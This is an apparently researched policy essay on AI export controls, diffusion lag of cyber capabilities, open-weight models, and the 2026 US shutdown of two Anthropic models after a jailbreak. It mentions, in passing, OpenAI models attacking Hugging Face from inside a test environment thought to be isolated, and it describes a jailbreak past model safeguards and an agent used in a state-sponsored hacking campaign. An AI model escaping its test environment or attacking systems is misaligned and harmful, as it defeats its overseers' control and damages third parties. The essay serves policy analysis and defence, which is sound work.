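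The two limits that Anthropic defended have majority support but rank last. More people supported a ban on all autonomous military action than a ban on the lethal kind, although anyone who supports the broader ban should also support the narrower one. This suggests that answers depended a good deal on wording.

The survey is a useful record of expert opinion but a poor estimate of what officials in general believe. More than 93 percent of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so it largely missed officers who simply use the tools. Even a random sample of 111 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the 52 percent result on surveillance might not reflect a majority. IST also had interests in the subject, since it ran the survey with money from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and the D.C. Circuit lists it among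 those that filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Almost any correction for these problems would still leave strong support for human control of nuclear weapons, but the narrower majorities might disappear.

The survey also closed six days before OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Respondents might have been more pessimistic about controlling agents if they had been asked a week later.

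### Allies and foreign models

NSPM-11 protects the United States against its suppliers and its adversaries. An ally that buys an American model also has to consider what the American government might do. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, observes that the fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon could not have happened the same way in Europe. A European ministry may agree with its supplier on every term and still lose the service, as foreign customers learned when American export controls took two Claude models off the market in June 2026.

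AI sovereignty is a state's ability to keep using the AI it depends on, on its own terms and without another government's permission. Buying from several companies does less to secure this ability when one government can halt exports from all of them. Suppose each of three American suppliers has a 5 percent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same year is one in 8,000. If there is also a 2 percent chance that Washington halts exports from all three that year, the chance of losing them all rises to about one in 50.

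An ally can also keep a copy of the weights on its own soil. This protects it from a sudden shutdown, though not from a refusal to send the next version. Open-weight models offer more protection because nobody can withdraw them, and their lag of some months behind the best private models matters little for translation or logistics. But the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a ministry that adopts one avoids the risk of an American embargo and takes on the risk of hidden flaws. NSPM-11 directs the State Department to work with allies on threats from foreign AI, so using a Chinese model could also cause diplomatic trouble.

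Training a national model removes both dangers, but it is very expensive, and the result will probably be weaker than a model the ministry could have bought. Most allies would do better to use the best foreign model for ordinary work and keep an open-weight model ready on domestic computers for tasks that cannot be interrupted. This works only if staff rehearse the switch, since the Pentagon needed months to make its own.

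Dependence is a concern outside the West too. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a July 2026 investigation by The Insider, Der Spiegel and Le Monde that described a proposed exchange of Russian combat data from Ukraine for Chinese AI capacity. According to Ukrainian intelligence, a Russian drone already benefits from it. Ukraine is an interested party, but if the account is right, Russia has chosen to depend on a partner rather than go without that capacity.

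### Does capability or adoption set the pace?

American policy assumes that better models bring military advantage. NSPM-11 calls for "technical overmatch" and a "decisive and enduring AI advantage". The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 holds that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned models. Hendrycks and his co-authors go further and argue that a large enough lead could let one state neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons.

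In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) argue that AI's effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, though they accept that AI will transform society and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended work. Intelligence assessments and campaign plans are mostly open-ended.

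A small calculation shows what is at stake between the two views. What counts in the field is the age of the model that soldiers actually use:

*months behind the frontier = lag of the country's best models + time to adopt them*

Suppose the United States has the newest models but takes 18 months, the top of Saunders' range, to certify one and train people to use it. A rival whose models are six months behind, but whose army adopts them in six months, would be using models only 12 months behind the frontier, so its soldiers would have better tools than the Americans. If the United States cut its adoption time to four months, it would lead by eight months.

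The evidence from the Pentagon mostly supports Kapoor and his colleagues. The department gave up what some of its users considered the best model, and the problems people reported were recertification, retraining and lost productivity. Nobody has shown publicly that using a weaker model hurt the department in the field, though any such harm would probably be secret. The practitioners in IST's survey also said the obstacles were in staff, data and purchasing.

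Mythos is the main evidence on the other side. The government was discussing its use with Anthropic while defending the ban in court, which suggests that officials considered a large enough lead in hacking worth an awkward exception. A small team can use a hacking model without retraining an army, so adoption causes little delay.

NSPM-11 aims to shorten the time it takes to adopt AI models. If it succeeds, leads in capability will matter more than they do now. But testers use some of that time to find faults, and operators use it to learn how a model behaves. An army that cuts its adoption time from 18 months to four may field a better model than its rival but understand it less well.

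## When is it worth restricting a capability early?

Early restriction means limiting access to a capability, or to the chips and weights needed to build it, before anyone has shown that it is strategically important. Officials who act this early have little evidence of danger and may restrict the wrong thing, but if they wait to learn more, a developer may meanwhile release weights that nobody can recall. Xavier (2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma" in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, using a term from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. He argues that governments cannot wait for proof of every risk, but that speculation alone does not justify broad restrictions.

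### A rule for deciding

A simple rule compares restricting now with waiting. Let *p* be the chance that the capability becomes strategic, and *L* the loss the country would then suffer if nobody restricted it. Acting early avoids a share *e* of that loss. Waiting for better evidence and then acting avoids a share *w*, which is usually smaller. Early restriction is worthwhile if

*p × L × (e − w) > cost*

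A country that restricts a capability early loses sales, slows research and denies users the benefits of using it, even if the capability never becomes strategic.

With the invented values *p* = 0.1, *L* = 100, *e* = 0.5 and *w* = 0.1, the expected loss is 9 if the government waits and 5 if it acts early, so early restriction is worth a cost of up to 4. The restriction would prove unnecessary nine times out of ten, but at a cost of 3 it would still be worthwhile. The next table keeps *L* at 100 and changes the other values, which are also invented.

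| Situation | *p* | *e* | *w* | Early restriction is worth up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 |
| A domestic developer is about to release the weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| A foreign developer is about to release similar weights | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| The government has good monitoring | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| The capability is unlikely to matter | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

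Open-weight release lowers *w* because a late rule cannot control copies already on private computers. This is a reason to act before the release if the developer is domestic. If the developer is abroad, a domestic restriction prevents little of the harm, so *e* also falls and little case remains for acting early.

Good monitoring raises *w*, because officials who learn of a danger quickly can wait and still act in time. In the starting case, early restriction leaves an expected loss of 5, so if it costs 2, its total burden is 7. Waiting with good monitoring leaves an expected loss of 6, so it is the better plan if the monitoring and any later restriction together cost less than 1.

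Officials can apply the rule without a precise estimate of *p*. At a cost of 2, early restriction is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 5 percent, so officials who disagree about whether it is 10 or 30 percent can still agree on what to do. The rule's weak point is *L*, because anyone can justify almost any restriction by imagining a large enough disaster. A government should therefore have to defend its estimates of *p* and *L* separately. It should also estimate *e* for each adversary, since a restriction may stop a criminal who rents a model but barely slow a state with its own laboratories.

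### How quickly does a capability get cheaper?

The value of *e* depends largely on the diffusion lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. One way to estimate this lag is to measure how fast the compute needed to reproduce the capability falls.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that

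*capability = k × log(compute) + b*

where *b* stands for the quality of the training methods and *k* for how much extra compute helps. They estimated *k* at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, because developers had trained the models within each family in the same way at different sizes. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Better methods therefore let the logarithm of compute fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or 1.77, without any loss of capability. Since e^1.77 is about 6 (here e is the mathematical constant 2.718), the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

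The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to fiftyfold, mostly because *k* is hard to determine. The newest Llama family alone gives 20, while the older two give 4 and 5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites lower estimates, including one where the compute required halves every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7 times a year. The table below shows how long a developer with less compute would take to reach a fixed capability if it learned new methods as they appeared and its own compute did not grow.

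| Yearly efficiency gain | Follower has a tenth of the compute | Follower has a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 times | 2.3 years | 4.6 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 20 times | 0.8 years | 1.5 years |

Chips get cheaper too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. Together with a sixfold annual efficiency gain, that would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to about $13 million after one year and $1.6 million after two. A government that wanted to detect everyone able to train such a model would have to monitor a rapidly growing number of computers.

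Small groups may benefit less than these averages suggest. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, one analysis accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more at larger scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and changes independent of scale contributed a factor of only about 2.6. But most people who want a capability never train a model and instead wait for someone else to publish the weights.

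### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Comparing open-weight models with closed ones gives a more direct estimate of the lag. According to Epoch AI, the best open models have been an average of four months behind in general capability since January 2026. CAISI put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, as Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. For cyber skills, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months in October. The real gaps may be larger. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate them by almost a factor of two.

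Testers can have little time to assess a model before its weights are published. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published preliminary results from their joint assessment on 23 July, four days before that deadline. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open model.

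The assessment doesn't state the lag in months, but earlier results allow a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps in the same simulated attack, so Kimi K3 was about five months behind on that task. Kimi K3 still fell short of Mythos Preview's April performance in writing full exploits, so that lag was more than three months and growing.

A criminal may do better with a weaker model that complies than with a stronger one that refuses. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The closed models were tested without theirs, but *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that ordinary customers do not get them in that form. Open models are also cheap. AISI spent roughly $85 on a full-length attempt at a simulated network attack with the closed Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with the open GLM-5.2.

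The gap in exploit-writing soon narrowed. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had deliberately trained to find vulnerabilities. The model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, slightly above Mythos Preview's result in April. Z.ai gave selected security partners two weeks with the model before publishing the weights, and admitted that it would have no control over the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

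Mythos Preview had shown a similar skill in April, so the lag for this kind of attack was at most about half a year. Restricting only American models would have delayed a patient attacker by about that long.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

Half a year can still be useful if defenders prepare during it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the period between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its spread an "adaptation buffer". She accepts that AI could help terrorists and criminals cause enormous harm, but thinks that trying to keep a dangerous capability from them indefinitely will fail.

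Toner's reason is that the frontier gets more expensive to reach while any fixed level of capability gets cheaper. A government can watch the few companies that build the largest models. But the ability to help a novice attack a power grid stays dangerous after it becomes common, and more people can afford it each year. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up suspecting anyone who owned a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

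The time that defenders have is roughly

*months to prepare = warning before the capability appears + diffusion lag + delay from restriction*

Toner wants to lengthen the first and third of these. Better forecasts and tests would give earlier warning, and developers could keep new capabilities private for a while. With three months of warning, a six-month lag and a two-month delay, defenders would have 11 months. That is plenty of time to patch a browser that updates itself overnight, but less than a fifth of the time needed for a five-year migration to new encryption. A short restriction cannot protect slow systems unless their owners started upgrading them long before.

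A delay by itself mostly postpones harm. If hospitals do nothing during the 11 months, they will be as exposed at the end as at the beginning, so *e* will be small. Toner's examples of useful work include helping operators of critical infrastructure change their security practices, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* makes the related argument that limits on development and spread become less feasible as more developers appear.

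Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, especially if several threats arrive together or a new technique suddenly improves models that are already public. Her argument also covers only misuse, not competition between states at the frontier or AI systems that escape human control. She notes that export controls on chips cannot stop someone from running eight processors in a basement, but they might limit how many countries can build the clusters that train the largest models.

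### Export limits on fast computers

The United States has tried to restrict computing power before. In the 1990s it required licences to export fast computers to countries such as China, Russia and India. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a 1998 study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Patrick Homer, examined whether the premises behind the policy still held. Those premises were that important military problems required such machines, that hostile countries were capable of using them, and that the machines had features that made control possible.

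The third premise weakened fastest. Regulators measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and kept raising the level above which exporters needed a licence.

| Date | Licence needed for China, Russia and similar destinations |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| August 2000 | Above 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | Above 190,000 MTOPS, up from 85,000 |

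GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, counted seven revisions to the export control threshold for computers since 1993, which together raised it nearly a thousandfold. The threshold rose partly because ordinary computers got faster and partly because engineers could link many small machines into clusters that work as one. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) describes clusters of freely available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), two and a half times the limit President Bill Clinton had just set.

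The controls still caused some delay. Officials at Los Alamos told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one, because without a vendor's software people had to schedule work and move data by hand. In 2002 GAO reported that countries of concern had struggled to build the kind of machines the new threshold would let them buy. Nobody knows how long the delay was, partly because the United States could not check how buyers in places such as China used many of the computers it had exported.

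The cost is uncertain too. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* cites a 1987 National Academy of Sciences estimate that export controls cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year, but that figure covers all export controls, not just those on computers. For the most powerful computers, the cost was probably modest by 2002, since Commerce Department data showed only a small market for them in countries of concern.

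The last increase also shows how a government can misjudge a diffusion lag. The White House justified it by predicting that servers of that speed would be widely available by early 2002, and named ten companies. When GAO contacted them, only Unisys was making such a server. The prediction had come from the computer industry, which wanted the limit raised, and the Commerce Department had done no formal study of foreign supply. AI companies have similar interests, since developers of open models gain if officials think a capability has already spread, and developers of closed models may gain if officials think it has not.

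### Encryption controls

Encryption was harder to control than computers because it is only information. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, recounts how the American government limited exports of encryption software, proposed backdoors that would let it read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with the code of the RSA algorithm.

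For much of the 1990s, companies could generally export mass-market software only with 40-bit keys. Such a key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a machine that tests a billion a second would try them all in 18 minutes. In 1996 Clinton took commercial encryption off the munitions list and put it under the Commerce Department, which let companies export software with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys. The same machine would need more than two years to try every 56-bit key. In January 2000 new rules let companies sell retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a government review.

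The export controls probably delayed the arrival of strong encryption in ordinary products sold abroad, which would have helped American intelligence agencies. They did much less against a determined criminal or foreign government, who could copy the code. How much intelligence they preserved is secret, but some of the harm they did became public long afterwards, in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using weak keys left over from the export rules. By then, strong encryption had become essential to online shopping and banking.

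AI resembles both precedents. Training a frontier model requires scarce chips, and American firms had 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. That gives the US government something physical to control, as it had with fast computers. But once someone publishes the weights, the model is a file that anyone can copy, like an encryption program. Early restriction therefore has its best chance before the weights are public, though the American Action Forum concludes from Cold War experience that export controls can slow a rival but not stop it.

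### The case for waiting

Kapoor and Narayanan make the best argument against restricting AI early. They are most wary of measures that respond to predicted harm, burden companies that did not cause it, and bypass normal lawmaking. They argue that because rivals can match frontier models within months, a government will have to extend its restrictions to open-weight models, online access and perhaps the movement of researchers to keep them working. A country that relies on a single barrier also loses its protection if a cheaper training method gets around it.

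They would spend the effort on resilience, which means helping hospitals, schools and power grids withstand attacks and recover from them. In the decision rule, resilience lowers *L* whether or not the attacker uses AI. Real attacks offer some support for this approach. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. But Woodward and Rogoyski write that the campaigns seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

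Restriction can also hurt defenders directly. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to investigate the July attack by OpenAI's models because safeguards prevented leading American models from helping. An earlier ban on capable open models would have removed that option.

One reply is that waiting keeps the choice open only while a capability can still be recalled. Once a model's weights are released, *w* is close to zero, even if the new evidence is good. Another reply is that building resilience takes time, and a restriction can provide it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have invested too little in resilience, and that hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. Like Anthropic, they compare AI with fuzzers, which became defensive tools, but an attacker who found a bug with a fuzzer usually still had to write the exploit.

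Kapoor and Narayanan's warning about escalation is convincing when applied to a permanent ban on a capability that keeps getting cheaper. It is weaker against a restriction that ends on a fixed date after a few months, since nobody has to extend it when rivals catch up. They themselves regard American chip controls as a modest intervention and think voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time. Their remaining disagreement with Toner about misuse is small, because all three would use a short delay to prepare and don't expect it to last.

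### Triggers agreed in advance

Xavier proposes a middle course in which governments decide beforehand what evidence would lead to which restriction. If a model passed a certain test, for example, stricter access controls or an independent review would begin automatically. This raises *w*, because officials would settle the response before the danger appeared. If the diffusion lag is six months and a government takes five months to notice a capability and agree on a rule, the rule can help for one month. If a trigger cut that delay to one month, the rule could help for five.

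The trigger has to measure the right skill, and SWE-Bench Verified would have been a poor predictor of exploits. The trigger also has to apply early enough. Woodward and Rogoyski note that regulators concentrate on the terms of public release, but the July attack began inside a test that OpenAI believed was isolated, so a trigger that took effect only at release would have come too late.

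## What happened when the United States restricted AI models and access to them?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the requirement 18 days later. This was the first time it had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The government has also tried less drastic measures, such as testing models before release and limiting Chinese companies' use of chips abroad.

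### The June shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked most requests that might help a hacker. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. The government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted in a Reuters story published by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

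Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but also competes with it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

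Accounts of what followed differ. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) quotes a source familiar with Anthropic as saying that the company got 90 minutes to pull the model and no earlier warning of a security threat. Both accounts could be true if the request and the deadline came in the same round of calls.

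In a letter that arrived that Friday afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He required a licence for any export and for any transfer to a foreign person inside the United States, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". The rule applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that such a control could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

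In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. It added that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly every new frontier model.

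The two sides then negotiated almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5 even though it had fewer safeguards, probably because the government knew exactly who would use it. The controls on both models ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

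Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its models, warn it promptly of serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for testing.

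### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic repeated Amazon's work with other models, and several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit demonstration. If these tests are right, anyone who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have got the same help that evening from a model still on sale, and the restriction would have prevented almost none of the harm this finding could cause.

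The government may have feared a broader bypass, since one that brings out a routine skill can be a first step towards one that brings out the rest of a model's skills. Anthropic tested only what Amazon's researchers had obtained, and it had a strong interest in the result. It says that researchers at CAISI, the government's own testing centre, found both its old and its new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is reporting their view accurately, the shutdown is harder to explain.

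Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. He told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, S&P Global (2026) reports. He said CAISI handles such evaluations. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter, and said the law did not require them to. The government has not published its evaluation, so outsiders cannot compare it with Anthropic's.

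The trouble arose partly because the two sides had no common measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The proposed measure scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on at least the first two.

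Some observers suspected a political motive because the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court. Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth celebrated the order and that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar capabilities, though this evidence is circumstantial. Two weeks later the administration also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, which suggests that its worry about cyber capability was real. However, that was a request made before launch, while Anthropic had received an order after its model was already out.

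### Is using a model an export?

Under the deemed-export rule in US export law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, if a company in Texas shows a controlled chip design to a Chinese engineer who works there on a visa, the law treats the design as exported to China.

A person who uses Fable 5 never sees a design. The prompt goes to a server and an answer comes back, while the model stays where it is. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things that the government might claim to control:

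- **The weights.** They fit the definition of technology best. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect the company's foreign staff and not its customers.
- **The answers.** The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, and an answer that helps to build a cyberweapon might qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter named the models, not their answers, and did not say which controlled items the answers would help to make.
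- **Access to the running model.** This is what the order restricted, and it has the weakest legal support. The bureau published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of software as outside export control when no technology or source code changes hands, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains.

In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The law firm Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that current law does not cover remote use. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislatures sometimes confirm a power that an agency already has.

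The Commerce Department's best reply is that access to a model gives away some of the technology itself if enough of the model's answers can reproduce its skills. Training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities is called distillation. *Harvard Law Review* compares it with reverse-engineering ordinary software. Engineers can recover something like the source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs. The comparison helps Anthropic only while distillation remains as slow and imperfect as reverse-engineering.

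The order's breadth raised a separate problem. One of the two provisions that Lutnick cited deals with military intelligence users in particular countries, but he applied it to every foreign person in the world. He used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department regularly sends such letters about chip sales to named Chinese buyers, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick twelve questions in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), including whether he had followed the public notice process that the 2018 export control law sets out for emerging technologies.

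No court has ruled on whether the department had the power to issue the order. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded every power the department could claim. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. Anthropic never sued over the order. HSF Kramer, another law firm, concludes that cooperating with regulators may bring faster and better results than litigation. That is sensible advice for a single company, but if every company follows it, the department can use the same legal theory again without a judge ever examining it.

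### Has review before release become licensing?

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, but said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, published on 26 June, that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The government approved a wide release by 8 July, 12 days after the preview began.

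In August the administration completed the framework that Executive Order 14409 had called for. It is unpublished, but people briefed on it described it to reporters. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During a review of up to 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

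The framework excludes open models and explicitly does not restrict them after release. This gap is serious because a developer can repair or withdraw a closed model after a mistake, as Anthropic did, but cannot recall open weights. The exemption matters less because the strongest open models are Chinese and their developers would be unlikely to submit them anyway, but an American developer could one day release a stronger open model.

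The government has not published its AI review framework, and an official told The Next Web that the government did not have to circulate it just because it was unclassified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview and that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the text published. A company that has read the rules can plan its testing and launch date around them, which a newcomer cannot do.

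Critics with different political views describe the result as a licensing system. Adam Conner makes the fullest case in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step created such a system, but argues that the government now sets the standards for a model, influences who gets it early and decides when the public may have it. He warns that an administration could secretly name one political party a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also calls it a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

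A developer may still release a model without asking anyone, so the critics are formally wrong. But Kessler told the House committee that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model whose developer stays outside the order's process, and that companies now know it. A company that has just watched a rival lose its main product for 18 days will take that seriously. For the few leading developers of closed models, review therefore works much like a licence, but without the usual protections for an applicant, such as published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal. The public evidence for this comes largely from one release, GPT-5.6, and would be weaker if a leading developer skipped the review and faced no consequences.

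### The cost to defenders and allies

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the June order. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that a researcher who had reviewed Amazon's findings called the government's response an "own goal" because the requests were ones that normal defenders would make. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) says that the withdrawal also stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world.

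In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), five Democratic senators argued more broadly in August that if customers cannot predict when Washington will withdraw an American model, they will avoid relying on one for important work, and some will choose a Chinese model instead. As evidence, the senators say that the share price of a blacklisted Chinese AI company roughly doubled after 12 June. That is at most evidence of what investors expected, and it does not show that customers switched. The senators' other example is Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model after the July attack. That case involved American developers' own safeguards rather than an export order, though the senators suspect that fear of the government makes developers overcautious.

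Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues against reading the episode as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. In *The Anthropic episode*, he accepts that the order may have addressed a legitimate security concern. He is probably right about intent, since Americans lost access as well. But whatever the intent, a foreign hospital planning for next year has to consider that Washington is able to cut off its access.

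The government's case is that waiting is also risky. If a foreign intelligence service had used an unrestricted Mythos to break into American networks, a later order could not have undone the damage. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, writes that loose controls let an able competitor obtain dangerous technology, while strict ones deprive American firms of revenue and encourage buyers to develop alternatives, as happened with night-vision equipment and commercial satellites. He also doubts that any technical fix is permanent, which weakens Anthropic's hope of settling the matter with a better classifier. Reinsch concludes that the United States does better by advancing faster than by holding back its rival.

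*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that attention to closed frontier models may draw effort away from ordinary protections such as secure logins and resistance to phishing. Those protections help no matter which AI model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none.

### Vetted access, rented chips and distillation

A government or a company can also restrict who uses a model, who rents the chips to build one, or who uses a model's answers to copy it. The table compares these measures with the two that the US government used in June.

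| Measure | What it restricts | Whom it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for foreign access to a model | All foreign use of a named model | Users of similar models; American criminals | Sudden loss of service, even for Americans |
| Review before release | The date and terms of a launch | Developers of open models; companies that decline | Delay; advantage to firms that know the rules |
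| Vetted access | Use of a model's most dangerous skills | Thieves of approved accounts; users of open models | Defenders without approval go without |
| Rule on remote use of chips | Large-scale computing for Chinese companies | Users of finished models and of other chips | Lost sales; harmless research slows too |
| Action against distillation | Mass collection of a model's answers | Patient copiers; anyone who already has the answers | Surveillance of customers; wrongly closed accounts |

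**Vetted access.** Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its most capable hacking models through Project Glasswing and vets security users through its Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI vets government applicants to its equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, the same way it vets commercial customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

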